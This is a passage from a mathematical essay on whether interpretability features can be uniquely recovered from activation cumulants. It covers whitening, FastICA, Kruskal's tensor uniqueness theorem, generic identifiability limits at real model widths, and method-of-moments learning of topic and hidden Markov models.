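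The result holds for exact cumulants; with finite data, noise still makes the estimates less accurate. It also requires the noise to be Gaussian and independent of the sources. In a real activation, the noise is whatever a linear sum of features leaves out, and neither condition is guaranteed. Non-Gaussian noise would add its own higher cumulants, which could produce spurious features in the decomposition.

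### Whitening, step by step

Most algorithms for square dictionaries first whiten the activations, which leaves only a rotation to find, and then use a higher cumulant to find it. The whitening matrix is C^(−1/2) = U D^(−1/2) Uᵀ, where C = UDUᵀ is the estimated covariance, the columns of U are its perpendicular unit eigenvectors, and D is the diagonal matrix of its eigenvalues. Multiplying by this matrix shrinks the directions of high variance and stretches those of low variance.

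With sources of variance one, C = AAᵀ, and the whitened dictionary Ã = C^(−1/2)A satisfies

ÃÃᵀ = C^(−1/2) AAᵀ C^(−1/2) = I.

A square matrix with this property has perpendicular columns of length one. For example, the features (1, 0) and (1, 1) have the covariance [[2, 1], [1, 1]], whose inverse square root is [[2, −1], [−1, 3]]/√5. Whitening turns the features into (2, −1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5, which are perpendicular, although the original features were 45° apart. Once an algorithm has found the whitened directions, multiplying them by C^(1/2) restores the original features.

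*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes whitening as solving half of the ICA problem, since only the rotation angles remain to be found.

Small eigenvalues make whitening fragile because it divides by their square roots, which magnifies any errors in them. Janzamin and colleagues note that practitioners often apply PCA first and whiten only the important directions. However, PCA may discard the direction of a sparse feature, since an on/off feature with p = 0.001 contributes a variance of only about 0.001 times its squared length.

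Gaussian noise does not change the higher cumulants, but it changes the covariance to AAᵀ + N, so whitening no longer makes the features perpendicular. In the example above, adding noise of variance one to each coordinate reduces the angle between the two whitened features from 90° to 66°. *Blind Signal Separation in the Presence of Gaussian Noise* (2012) replaces whitening with *quasi-whitening*, which makes the features perpendicular but not necessarily equal in length.

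The fourth cumulant can supply a suitable matrix. Multiplying it by a vector u along two of its four indices, and summing over them, leaves

κ₄(s₁)(a₁·u)² a₁a₁ᵀ + … + κ₄(sₙ)(aₙ·u)² aₙaₙᵀ.

The noise does not affect this matrix, which can replace C in the whitening step if every κ₄(sⱼ) is positive and u is not perpendicular to any feature. On/off features have positive κ₄ when p is below 0.21. Two such matrices, made with different vectors u, would also allow the simultaneous diagonalisation that the previous section applied to two contexts.

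### Orthogonal tensor decomposition

After whitening, the third cumulant of a square model has the form

T = λ₁ v₁⊗v₁⊗v₁ + … + λₙ vₙ⊗vₙ⊗vₙ,

where the vⱼ are perpendicular unit vectors. These are the whitened feature directions, with signs chosen so that each λⱼ is positive. Here we assume that no source has zero skewness.

A tensor version of the power method, a standard way to find eigenvectors of a matrix, recovers them. Start with a random unit vector u. Multiply T by u along two of its three indices, rescale the result to length one, and repeat. Because the vⱼ are perpendicular, the multiplication gives

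λ₁(u·v₁)² v₁ + … + λₙ(u·vₙ)² vₙ.

Each step squares the component of u along every feature and multiplies it by λⱼ. If two features have equal λ and u starts with components 0.8 and 0.6, the ratio of the smaller to the larger falls from 0.75 to 0.56, 0.32, 0.10, 0.01 and 0.0001 in five steps. By then, u is almost exactly the first feature. Subtracting λ₁v₁⊗v₁⊗v₁ from T and starting again gives the next feature.

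The ordinary power method would make no progress here. It multiplies each component by its eigenvalue without squaring the component, so equal eigenvalues leave the ratio at 0.75. Equal eigenvalues make a matrix's eigenvectors non-unique, a problem that equal λ do not cause for tensors.

The tensor iteration also leaves other vectors unchanged, such as an equal mixture of v₁ and v₂ when their λ are equal. This mixture is unstable because a slight advantage for either feature grows at every step. Janzamin and colleagues show that the vⱼ are the only stable end points, and that the starting points that don't lead to one of them form a set of measure zero. This also proves that the decomposition is unique, since any other orthogonal decomposition of T would have to consist of the same stable points.

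Most symmetric tensors have no orthogonal decomposition. At d = 4,096, a rotation and the values λⱼ provide only 8.4 million free parameters to match about 11 billion distinct entries. Unlike a good fit to two covariance matrices, a good fit to a whole third cumulant would therefore be evidence that the sources' third cumulant is nearly diagonal. Estimated tensors contain sampling errors, so we shouldn't expect an exact fit even if the model is true.

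### FastICA

The fourth cumulant tensor at d = 4,096 has about 12 trillion distinct entries. FastICA, an algorithm Aapo Hyvärinen and Erkki Oja introduced in 1997, applies the same idea to this tensor without building it. With kurtosis as its measure of non-Gaussianity, it works as follows.

1. Centre and whiten the activations.
2. Choose a random unit vector u.
3. Compute the average of (u·x)³x over the data, and subtract 3u.
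4. Rescale the result to length one, and call it u.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until u stops changing, apart from its sign.
6. Search for the next feature among the directions perpendicular to those already found.

To see why step 3 works, write wⱼ for the component of u along whitened feature j. The component of the average along that feature is

wⱼ³(average of sⱼ⁴) + 3wⱼ(sum of wₖ² over the other features).

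Since u has length one, the sum in brackets is 1 − wⱼ², so subtracting 3wⱼ leaves wⱼ³(average of sⱼ⁴ − 3), which is κ₄(sⱼ)wⱼ³. This is the power method again, with cubes in place of squares. *Tensor decompositions for learning latent variable models* (2012) notes this connection. With equal kurtosis and the same starting ratio of 0.75, the ratio falls to 0.42, 0.075 and 0.0004 in three steps.

FastICA can also be understood as a search for the direction with the most extreme kurtosis. The excess kurtosis of u·x is the sum of κ₄(sⱼ)wⱼ⁴. For w of fixed length, the sum of wⱼ⁴ is largest when only one component is nonzero, so if all the κ₄(sⱼ) are positive, the peaks are at the features. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* uses the same fact to connect ICA with sparsity, because rotating whitened data to maximise the fourth powers also makes the recovered sources sparse.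 So for square dictionaries and sparse independent sources, fourth-order methods and sparsity-seeking methods have the same target.

Finding features one at a time lets errors accumulate, because each search depends on the directions found earlier. A symmetric version updates all directions together and makes them perpendicular again after each step. Wei (2014) explains in *A study of the fixed points and spurious solutions* that this version avoids the accumulation but does unnecessary computation when only a few features are wanted.

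An equal mixture of features is an unstable resting point here too, and u moves slowly near it, so a loose stopping rule may accept the mixture as a feature. Wei therefore recommends a strict rule. Outliers can also cause failure, because an input with a projection ten times the usual size gets ten thousand times the usual weight when projections are raised to the fourth power. *Gravitational-wave Extraction using Independent Component Analysis* (2025) mentions this sensitivity as a reason to replace kurtosis with a function that grows more slowly. With kurtosis and exact averages, only features are stable, but Wei found that the usual replacements can have stable end points that are not features for some sources with two unequal peaks.

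### Why whitening cannot make an overcomplete dictionary orthogonal

We can whiten activations in superposition, as *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) points out, but this will not make the features perpendicular. Whitening still gives ÃÃᵀ = I, which makes the d rows of Ã perpendicular. If Ã is square, its columns, which are the features, are also perpendicular. But when n exceeds d, there are too many columns to all be perpendicular, whatever linear change of coordinates we use. The power method then loses its guarantee, because multiplying by one feature also picks up parts of the others.

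The three colours show how badly this can go. With sources of equal variance, their covariance is already a multiple of the identity, so whitening only changes the scale. If the sources also have the same fourth cumulant, the fourth cumulant of the activations along a direction at angle θ is proportional to

cos⁴θ + cos⁴(θ − 120°) + cos⁴(θ + 120°),

which equals 9/8 at every angle. No direction has higher kurtosis than any other, so FastICA has nothing to find.

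The colours are still identifiable from the full distribution, as the hexagon of activations showed. The colour amounts in that example were independent and uniform, so their third and fifth cumulants are zero by symmetry, and the sixth cumulant is the first to distinguish the colours from other directions. With sixth powers in place of fourth, the sum above varies between 27/32 and 33/32 and is largest along the three colour directions.

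## How many features can be pinned down when they outnumber the dimensions?

Although whitening can't make the features of an overcomplete dictionary perpendicular, the cumulant tensor can still have a unique decomposition. How many features it can determine depends on what we assume about the dictionary. In 4,096 dimensions, the best-known theorem covers 6,143 features at order three, while a theorem about almost all dictionaries covers 2.8 million. If no source is Gaussian, the full distribution of the activations determines any number of features, as long as no two directions lie on the same line.

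### Kruskal's condition

Joseph Kruskal proved the best-known uniqueness theorem in 1977. The *Kruskal rank* of a matrix is the largest k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. The three colour directions have Kruskal rank two, since any two of them are independent but all three sum to zero. Kruskal rank can be much lower than ordinary rank. For example, if two columns lie on one line, the Kruskal rank is one, whatever the other columns are.

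Suppose that a third-order tensor is a sum of r terms aⱼ⊗bⱼ⊗cⱼ. Let k₁, k₂ and k₃ be the Kruskal ranks of the three matrices whose columns are the aⱼ, the bⱼ and the cⱼ. If

k₁ + k₂ + k₃ ≥ 2r + 2,

then the tensor has no decomposition with fewer terms, and only one with r terms, apart from order and scale. For a tensor of order m, the condition becomes

k₁ + k₂ + … + kₘ ≥ 2r + m − 1.

Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan (2013), in *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability*, credit this extension to Sidiropoulos and Bro.

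In a cumulant tensor, r is the number of features n, and every factor matrix is the dictionary A, apart from scale. If A has Kruskal rank k, the condition is mk ≥ 2n + m − 1. The Kruskal rank of an overcomplete dictionary is at most d, so n can be at most 3d/2 − 1 at order three and 2d − 3/2 at order four. The condition therefore allows some superposition, but each further order adds only about d/2 features. A dictionary with ten features per dimension would need cumulants of order 21.

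The theorem also applies to covariances from several contexts. Their tensor has terms aⱼ⊗aⱼ⊗vⱼ, where vⱼ is the variance profile of source j. The condition is then 2d + k₃ ≥ 2n + 2, where k₃ is the Kruskal rank of the profiles and can't exceed the number of contexts. For 5,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, k₃ must be at least 10,002 − 8,192 = 1,810, so we would need at least 1,810 contexts. However many contexts there are, the condition covers at most 2d − 2 features, or 8,190 here.

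### Why the condition forces uniqueness

The 2 × 2 × 2 tensor T from the first section is small enough to show how this works. It is the sum of a₁⊗a₁⊗a₁ and a₂⊗a₂⊗a₂, with a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (1, 2). All three Kruskal ranks are two, and 2 + 2 + 2 = 2 × 2 + 2, so T just meets the condition. Its slices are

T₁ = [[2, 2], [2, 4]] and T₂ = [[2, 4], [4, 8]].

Add the slices with weights z = (z₁, z₂). The result is

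z₁T₁ + z₂T₂ = (z·a₁) a₁a₁ᵀ + (z·a₂) a₂a₂ᵀ.

We can compute the left side without knowing the features. Its determinant is 4z₁(z₁ + 2z₂), which is zero only if z is a multiple of (0, 1) or of (2, −1). On the right side, the matrix has rank two unless z is perpendicular to a₁ or a₂, in which case one term vanishes and the determinant is zero. The tensor therefore determines two lines, and the features are the directions perpendicular to them. Any other two-term decomposition must give the same two lines.

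With superposition, the weights that lower the rank still reveal the features. Suppose there are five features in four dimensions with Kruskal rank four, so that 4 + 4 + 4 = 2 × 5 + 2. The weighted sum of slices is a 4 × 4 matrix with five terms. A nonzero weight vector z can be perpendicular to at most three of the features. If it is perpendicular to three, two terms remain and the matrix has rank two. Otherwise the rank is at least three. The weights that give rank two therefore form ten lines, one for each choice of three features out of five. The three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to any one feature contains six of these lines, and no other three-dimensional subspace contains more than four. We can therefore identify the five subspaces, and each gives one feature.

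Bhargava, Schulman and Sivan turn this idea into a general proof in *An Algorithmic Proof of Kruskal's Tensor Decomposition Theorem*. They also show that any other decomposition with the same number of terms has the same Kruskal ranks, so the procedure would find it too. Since the procedure has only one output, the decomposition must be unique. Earlier proofs established uniqueness without showing how to compute the decomposition. Rhodes (2009) gave a short proof in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, and *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) gives a more geometric one.

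### One short of the condition

A small failing case comes from Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2016), in *Effective criteria for specific identifiability of tensors and forms*. If a and b are linearly independent, the tensor a⊗a⊗a + b⊗b⊗a has Kruskal ranks 2, 2 and 1, because both terms have a in the third place. The sum is five, and the condition requires six. The tensor also equals

½ (a + b)⊗(a + b)⊗a + ½ (a − b)⊗(a − b)⊗a.

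This is the ambiguity between the cat and car features and their two mixtures. The third factor is the same in both terms, so it cannot separate them. The same problem arises when the variances of two features stay in proportion across contexts.

The factor matrices of a cumulant tensor are all equal, so it can't fail in quite this way. But the fourth cumulant of the three colours also falls one short of the condition, because the Kruskal ranks sum to 4 × 2 = 8 and the condition requires 2 × 3 + 3 = 9. If the colours have equal fourth cumulants, the activations have the same fourth cumulant along every direction in the plane, as shown in the previous section. Turning all three colours by any angle therefore leaves the tensor unchanged, so no algorithm could recover them from it. At order five, the sum is 10 and the condition requires 10, so the fifth cumulant determines the colours if each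 source has a nonzero one. The fifth cumulant of a uniform source is zero, but the sixth cumulant determines the colours in that case, since the sum is 12 and the condition requires only 11.

Kruskal's inequality is sharp in the sense that no smaller sum of Kruskal ranks guarantees uniqueness by itself. *Toward a generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2018) presents a family of examples, due to Harm Derksen, in which the sum is one too small and uniqueness fails. Many tensors below the bound still have a unique decomposition, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

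One reason is that a single crowded group of features can lower the Kruskal rank of a whole dictionary. Suppose five features share a four-dimensional subspace and another 1,000 are linearly independent of them and of one another. The Kruskal rank is four, so at order three Kruskal's theorem covers at most five features and doesn't apply to this dictionary. Lovitz and Petrov (2021), in *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, replace the Kruskal ranks with a condition on each group of terms. For a cumulant of order m, every group of two or more features must satisfy

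2 × (number of features in the group) ≤ m × (dimension of their span − 1) + 1.

The five crowded features satisfy this condition with equality, since 10 = 3 × 3 + 1, and adding independent features to a group makes the condition easier to satisfy. The theorem therefore covers all 1,005 features. Checking the condition directly would be infeasible for a large dictionary, because the number of groups doubles with every added feature.

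Lim and Comon (2012) point out in *Blind Multilinear Identification* that even Kruskal's original condition is hard to check. They offer a cruder test based on μ, the largest absolute cosine between two directions. For a third cumulant, the test guarantees that a decomposition into n features is unique if 3(1 − μ)/μ ≥ 2n − 1. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, μ is at least about 0.016. Even at that minimum, the test covers fewer than 100 features, so it can't help with large overcomplete dictionaries.

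All these theorems compare a decomposition only with others that have no more terms. If we allow three terms, T has infinitely many decompositions, because it has four distinct entries and three features in two dimensions have six unknowns. Lovitz and Petrov also study these longer decompositions. For d linearly independent features, the shortest alternative at order m has d + m − 2 terms, so at order three one extra feature is enough to give a different dictionary. A unique decomposition of one cumulant tensor is therefore the unique *smallest* one, and using it to describe a network assumes that the network has the fewest features that could produce that tensor.

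### Grouping the indices of a higher-order tensor

From order five, we can pin down many more features by treating several indices as one. In a fifth cumulant, each feature direction a contributes a⊗a⊗a⊗a⊗a. Grouping the factors as (a⊗a)⊗(a⊗a)⊗a gives a third-order tensor with the same entries. Its first two factors lie in a space of d(d + 1)/2 dimensions, where many more vectors can be linearly independent than in the original d dimensions.

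In the colour example, the directions have Kruskal rank two, but the three matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ are linearly independent, so they have Kruskal rank three. The grouped condition, 3 + 3 + 2 ≥ 2 × 3 + 2, therefore holds with equality.

*On the identifiability of ternary forms* (2019) states the general criterion for symmetric tensors. For a generic dictionary (one outside some set of measure zero), the Kruskal rank of the products a⊗a is the smaller of n and d(d + 1)/2. At order five, the criterion then allows up to d²/2 + d − 1 features when d is even, compared with 5d/2 − 2 without grouping. In 4,096 dimensions, grouping raises the limit from 10,238 to about 8.4 million.

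Grouping doesn't help at order four, where the only useful split is (a⊗a)⊗a⊗a. For the numbers of features considered here, its condition is n + 2d ≥ 2n + 2, which gives the same limit as before, n ≤ 2d − 2. The improvement therefore requires fifth-order cumulants, which have about 10 quadrillion distinct entries in 4,096 dimensions.

Grouping the indices also discards some information, because it ignores the special form a⊗a of the grouped factors. Chiantini and colleagues (2016) proved that the grouped criterion works for almost all tensors within its range, but uniqueness usually extends well beyond that range.

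### Almost every dictionary

Counting unknowns and equations suggests a much higher limit. A cumulant tensor of order m has (d + m − 1)!/(m!(d − 1)!) distinct entries. Each feature has d unknowns: its direction, which takes d − 1 numbers, and its weight in the sum. The unknowns don't outnumber the entries as long as n is at most the number of entries divided by d. At orders three and four, that ratio is

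(d + 1)(d + 2)/6 and (d + 1)(d + 2)(d + 3)/24.

Rounded up, it is the *generic rank*, the number of terms that a typical symmetric tensor needs, apart from a few small exceptions.

A system with enough polynomial equations can still have several solutions. In *On generic identifiability of symmetric tensors of subgeneric rank*, Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2015) proved that, with three exceptions, a generic choice of directions and weights gives a tensor with exactly one decomposition whenever the order is at least three and the number of features is below the ratio. The exceptions are nine features in three dimensions at order six, eight in four dimensions at order four, and nine in six dimensions at order three. In each case the tensor has exactly two decompositions, and all three cases involve far fewer dimensions than a language model's layer.

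The theorem is stated for complex numbers, but it also holds for almost all real dictionaries. The exceptional dictionaries satisfy polynomial equations, and if every real dictionary satisfied those equations, every complex one would too, which the theorem rules out.

Uniqueness generally fails when the number of features equals the limit. For d = 4,096 at order three, the ratio is exactly 2,798,251, so with that many features there are as many unknowns as entries. A typical tensor then has finitely many decompositions, but more than one. *The Hitchhiker guide to* (2018) reports that uniqueness at the limit occurs only in three classical cases, which involve only two, three or four dimensions.

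### Using the whole distribution

Independent sources have diagonal cumulant tensors of every order, so a theorem about one cumulant tensor uses only part of what independence implies. Wang and Seigal note, citing an earlier theorem, that when no source is Gaussian, the whole distribution determines the dictionary if and only if no two of its directions lie on the same line. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) derives Comon's theorem for square dictionaries from a general result for dictionaries that meet this condition, since an invertible matrix never has two columns on the same line.

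The number of features has no upper limit here, even in two dimensions. Kruskal's condition gives some idea of why, since in a plane a cumulant of order m determines up to (m + 1)/2 features, and this number grows with m. This may help little in practice, because the condition would require a cumulant of order 1,999,999 for a million features in a plane.

Wang and Seigal's own theorem allows one Gaussian source. As the previous section explained, this source's direction affects only the covariance, and the other directions remain unique. Another direction can replace it only if the other sources, which may have Gaussian parts of their own, can make up the difference in covariance. Wang and Seigal prove that a dictionary is identifiable for every choice of sources with at most one Gaussian if and only if no two of its directions aⱼ lie on one line and no linear combination of the matrices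 aⱼaⱼᵀ equals bbᵀ for a new direction b.

Their example with three features in two dimensions, which the first section introduced, fails this test. Symmetric 2 × 2 matrices form a three-dimensional space, and the three matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ for a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (1, 1) already fill it. Every bbᵀ is therefore a combination of them. For b = (1, 2),

bbᵀ = −a₁a₁ᵀ + 2a₂a₂ᵀ + 2a₃a₃ᵀ = [[1, 2], [2, 4]].

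The activation was x = (e₁ + g₁ + g₂, e₂ + 2g₂), where e₁ and e₂ are exponential and g₁ and g₂ are Gaussian. The exponential parts fix the directions a₁ and a₂. The Gaussian part has covariance [[2, 2], [2, 4]], which we can split in at least two ways:

2a₂a₂ᵀ + 2a₃a₃ᵀ or a₁a₁ᵀ + bbᵀ.

Any Gaussian variation along a₁ or a₂ can belong to the first or second source, so only the last term in each split needs a source of its own. That source points along (1, 1) in one case and (1, 2) in the other. In fact, every direction (1, t) with t between 1 and 2 works, because

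[[2, 2], [2, 4]] = (2 − 2/t) a₁a₁ᵀ + (4 − 2t) a₂a₂ᵀ + (2/t)(1, t)(1, t)ᵀ,

and none of these variances is negative. The data therefore leave a whole range of directions open for the third feature.

More features can be pinned down in higher dimensions. The matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ span n of the d(d + 1)/2 dimensions of the space of symmetric matrices, and matrices of the form bbᵀ have d degrees of freedom. In general position, the span contains no matrices of the form bbᵀ except multiples of the aⱼaⱼᵀ as long as n + d ≤ d(d + 1)/2, or n ≤ d(d − 1)/2. Wang and Seigal prove that a generic dictionary is identifiable up to this limit. When d is a multiple of four, as 768 and 4,096 are, a generic dictionary with more features than this is not identifiable. But only the Gaussian direction can be ambiguous beyond the limit, so the limit matters little to someone looking for sparse features.

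They also show how to recover the dictionary from the second and fourth cumulants alone, provided that the dictionary is generic and within the limit, and that every non-Gaussian source has a nonzero fourth cumulant. Decomposing the fourth cumulant gives every direction except the Gaussian one. To find that direction, b, they search combinations of the covariance and the known aⱼaⱼᵀ for a new matrix of the form bbᵀ. In simulations with six to nine dimensions and exact cumulants, the errors were low up to the predicted limits and rose beyond them.

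Wang and Seigal also tried the method on 7 × 7 pixel image patches, so d = 49. They fitted 114 features separately to two halves of the data, each with 400,000 patches. The two sets of features looked alike, and the two Gaussian directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99. This is evidence that an overcomplete dictionary can be reproducible on real data. It is weaker evidence that the sources are independent, because a wrong model can produce the same wrong result in repeated fits, as Harshman warned about factor analysis.

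### The limits at real model widths

The table gives the largest number of features that each result covers for activations of length 768 and 4,096. The Kruskal rows assume that the dictionary has the highest possible Kruskal rank, and every row except the last assumes a generic dictionary or one with similar properties. The cumulants used must also be nonzero for every feature.

| Result | Largest n | d = 768 | d = 4,096 |
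|---|---|---|---|
| Kruskal, order three | 3d/2 − 1 | 1,151 | 6,143 |
| Kruskal, order four | 2d − 2 | 1,534 | 8,190 |
| Kruskal with grouping, order five | d²/2 + d − 1 | 295,679 | 8,392,703 |
| Generic uniqueness, order three | below (d + 1)(d + 2)/6 | 98,688 | 2,798,250 |
| Generic uniqueness, order four | below (d + 1)(d + 2)(d + 3)/24 | 19,022,176 | 2,867,507,712 |
| ICA with one Gaussian source | d(d − 1)/2 | 294,528 | 8,386,560 |
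| ICA with no Gaussian source | no limit | – | – |

An SAE with 32 features per dimension would have 24,576 features at the smaller width and 131,072 at the larger. Both are about 21 times Kruskal's limit at order three but well below the generic limit at that order. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features. Anthropic hasn't published the model's width, but a generic dictionary of that size would need about 14,300 dimensions to be unique at order three. At order four, 4,096 dimensions would be more than enough, since 34 million is about 1% of the generic limit for that width.

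These comparisons need care because researchers choose the size of an SAE before training it, and the network may have more or fewer features than that. Still, the number of features seems unlikely to rule out a unique decomposition at order four. However, the known efficient algorithms for finding the decomposition handle far fewer features than the generic theorem covers.

### Is a trained network's dictionary generic?

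A generic uniqueness theorem doesn't establish uniqueness for any particular dictionary. Chiantini and colleagues (2016) illustrate this with a deliberately naive test that classifies a decomposition as unique if it has few enough terms. On randomly drawn tensors, the test is correct with probability one wherever generic uniqueness holds. But it wrongly classifies a⊗a⊗a + b⊗b⊗a as unique, a case that a random draw would never produce. Training adjusts the directions in a network's dictionary to reduce prediction errors, so the dictionary isn't a random draw, and training may tend to produce special arrangements.

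The word embeddings of the first section suggest one such arrangement. Suppose a dictionary has separate directions for king, queen, man and woman, and king − man + woman equals queen exactly. The four directions then lie in a three-dimensional subspace. Restricted to this subspace, a third cumulant has 10 distinct entries, while four features have 12 unknowns. Infinitely many sets of four directions therefore give the same tensor, even if the whole dictionary is far below the generic limit. A fourth cumulant has 15 distinct entries in the subspace, and if every three of the four directions are linearly independent, Kruskal's condition holds because 4 × 3 = 12 exceeds the required 2 × 4 + 3 = 11.

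Neither the third nor the fourth cumulant can determine three directions that lie in one plane. Wang and Seigal show that a dictionary containing three such directions is also non-identifiable when one source may be Gaussian, no matter how few features it has. The pentagon in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues puts five features in a plane, so it doesn't meet Kruskal's condition below order nine. Evenly spaced directions like these are also hard to estimate, even when they are identifiable (*Identifiable but Hard to Estimate*, 2026).

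With one Gaussian source, some specially arranged dictionaries are identifiable with as many as 2^(d−1) features, far more than the generic limit of d(d − 1)/2.

Exact dependencies are probably rare in a real network, since even the king and queen relation is only approximate, but near-dependencies matter too. Bhaskara and colleagues proved a version of Kruskal's theorem for tensors known only approximately. It requires the smallest singular value of every group of k columns to be at least 1/τ, for some fixed number τ, which is stricter than requiring linear independence. The smallest singular value measures how close the columns are to being dependent. If the Kruskal ranks defined this way satisfy the usual inequality, any decomposition of bounded size that nearly fits the tensor has nearly the right directions. The tolerable error in the tensor shrinks polynomially as τ, the number of features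 or the dimension grows. Nearly dependent directions may therefore be unique in theory but still require very accurate cumulants to recover.

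## Which other models of hidden causes can be learned from moments?

The uniqueness results for cumulants assume independent sources, because independence makes a cumulant tensor a sum of rank-one terms, one for each feature. Other assumptions about hidden causes lead to sums of the same form, even when the causes are strongly dependent. In several of these models, for example, exactly one cause is present at a time. Kruskal's theorem and the decomposition algorithms still apply to the resulting tensors.

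### The method of moments

The statistician Karl Pearson introduced the approach in 1894, for measurements that come from two Gaussian distributions when nobody knows which measurement came from which. There are five unknowns: the means μ₁ and μ₂, the two variances, and the share p of measurements from the first distribution. Each moment gives one equation, starting with

average of x = pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₂.

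Pearson showed that the first six moments determine all the unknowns, as Janzamin and colleagues recount.

With more distributions, this approach needs moments of ever higher order, which are very hard to estimate. Vector data can avoid the problem, because products of different coordinates supply many equations at low order. Anandkumar, Hsu and Kakade (2012), in *A Method of Moments for Mixture Models and Hidden Markov Models*, learned a broad class of models from second and third moments alone. Vijayaraghavan gives the general recipe:

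1. Choose a model of how hidden causes produce the data.
2. Find a combination of moments that, under this model, equals a sum of rank-one terms built from the unknown parameters.
3. Estimate that combination from data and decompose it.
4. Read the parameters off the terms.

The second step takes the most ingenuity, since each model needs its own combination.

### Three views of one hidden class

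Suppose each input belongs to one of n hidden classes, and class h has probability w_h. We observe only three vectors x, y and z, called *views*, whose averages within class h are a_h, b_h and c_h. Assume that the views are *conditionally independent* given the class, which means that if we know the class, seeing some views gives no further information about the others.

Within class h, the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. The average of xᵢyⱼzₖ is therefore (a_h)ᵢ(b_h)ⱼ(c_h)ₖ, which is an entry of a_h⊗b_h⊗c_h. Averaging over the classes gives

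average of x⊗y⊗z = w₁ a₁⊗b₁⊗c₁ + … + wₙ aₙ⊗bₙ⊗cₙ.

This derivation does not depend on how a view varies around its class average. Unlike the noise in ICA, this variation need not be Gaussian, and it can differ between classes.

Suppose that one text in five is about sport. Three detectors each read a separate passage of a text and either fire or don't. Each fires on 70% of sport texts and 20% of other texts, and the detectors are conditionally independent given whether the text is about sport. The table compares this model with one in which half of all texts belong to the hidden class, and each detector fires on 50% of texts in that class and 10% of the rest.

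| How often | Class is 20% of texts | Class is 50% of texts |
|---|---|---|
| A given detector fires | 30% | 30% |
| A given pair fires together | 13% | 13% |
| All three fire together | 7.5% | 6.3% |

Only the triple frequency, which is how often all three detectors fire together, distinguishes the models. In general, a model with two classes and three detectors has seven unknowns: the size of one class and two firing rates for each detector. The single and pair frequencies give six equations, and the triple frequency gives the seventh.

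To recover the first model, write down how often detectors 1 and 2 fire or stay silent together. Let P be this table for all texts, and P₊ the part of it that comes from texts on which detector 3 also fires. Rows stand for detector 1 and columns for detector 2, with firing first:

P = [[0.13, 0.17], [0.17, 0.53]] and P₊ = [[0.075, 0.055], [0.055, 0.115]].

Then

P₊P⁻¹ = [[0.76, −0.14], [0.24, 0.14]].

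This matrix has eigenvalues 0.7 and 0.2, which are detector 3's firing rates in the two classes. Its eigenvectors, scaled to sum to one, are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8), which are the probabilities that detector 1 fires or stays silent in each class. Solving 0.7w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.3 gives the size of the sport class, w = 0.2.

The same calculation recovered features from two covariance matrices. Here detector 3 provides the second context, because sport makes up 47% of the texts on which it fires, compared with 20% of all texts.

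With longer vectors, Anandkumar and colleagues require every class to have positive probability and the class averages to be linearly independent in each view, so there can't be more classes than coordinates in a view. The eigenvector method is slightly less strict, because in one of the three views the averages can be linearly dependent as long as no two are proportional. If the classes have equal averages but different covariances, adding products of coordinates to each view may make the averages linearly independent.

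More views make it possible to learn more classes. Bhaskara and colleagues applied their approximate version of Kruskal's theorem to models with more classes than dimensions. They showed that ⌈2/δ⌉ + 1 views are enough if each view's matrix of class averages has a Kruskal rank, in their stricter sense, of at least δ times the number of classes. With ten classes per dimension, δ is at most 1/10, so this formula gives at least 21 views.

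### Topics, sequences and clusters

Three well-known models fit this scheme, the first and last after a correction to the third moment.

| Model | What is hidden | What must be linearly independent |
|---|---|---|
| Topic model | The topic or topics of each document | The topics' word probabilities |
| Hidden Markov model | A state that changes at each step | The states' average observations, and the columns of the transition matrix |
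| Spherical Gaussian mixture | The cluster of each data point | The cluster centres |

In the single-topic model from the first section, any three words of a document are three views of its topic. Each word is a vector with a 1 at its position in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere.

*Latent Dirichlet allocation* lets a document mix topics. Each document has its own topic proportions, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with positive parameters α₁, …, αₙ, whose sum is α₀. Each word then gets a topic drawn from those proportions. Two words may come from different topics, which adds cross terms to the third moment. Write aⱼ for the word probabilities of topic j, m for the average of x, and E for an average over documents. *Tensor decompositions for learning latent variable models* gives the correction that removes the cross terms:

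M₃ = E[x⊗y⊗z] − α₀/(α₀ + 2) × (E[x⊗y]⊗m + two similar terms) + 2α₀²/((α₀ + 1)(α₀ + 2)) × m⊗m⊗m.

In the two similar terms, m replaces y or x instead of z. For three different topics i, j and k, the three parts of this formula contribute 1, −3 and 2 times the same quantity, αᵢαⱼαₖ/(α₀(α₀ + 1)(α₀ + 2)), so these contributions cancel. The result is a sum of terms aⱼ⊗aⱼ⊗aⱼ with positive weights. The correction requires α₀ but not the individual αⱼ.

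As α₀ approaches zero, each document has only one topic and the correction vanishes. As α₀ grows, the coefficients approach 1 and 2, and M₃ becomes the third cumulant. The model therefore connects the two cases from earlier sections that give sums of rank-one terms, raw moments when features occur one at a time and cumulants when they are independent. Between these extremes, neither raw moments nor cumulants have this form. Researchers don't know in advance how features occur together in activations, so they may choose the wrong correction. This would leave cross terms in the tensor, which a decomposition may turn into spurious directions.

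In a *hidden Markov model*, the next state depends only on the current state, and each observation depends only on the state at that moment. Given the state at step 2, the observations at steps 1, 2 and 3 are conditionally independent, so they are three views of that state. Let O be the matrix whose columns are the states' average observations, and let column j of the transition matrix T list the probabilities of the states that can follow state j. For each state at step 2, the average observation is the matching column of O at step 2 and of OT at step 3. Decomposing the third moment gives both matrices, and together they give T. The method fails if two states have the same next-state probabilities, because their average observations at step 3 are then identical.

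Longer windows help when there are more states than the d dimensions of each observation. This happens in speech recognition, where a common toolkit used 39-dimensional observations and many more states. The past view can be the outer product of the last ℓ observations, and the future view can be the outer product of the next ℓ. Each view has d^ℓ entries, so the class averages can be linearly independent for far more than d states, but the method then requires a moment of order 2ℓ + 1.

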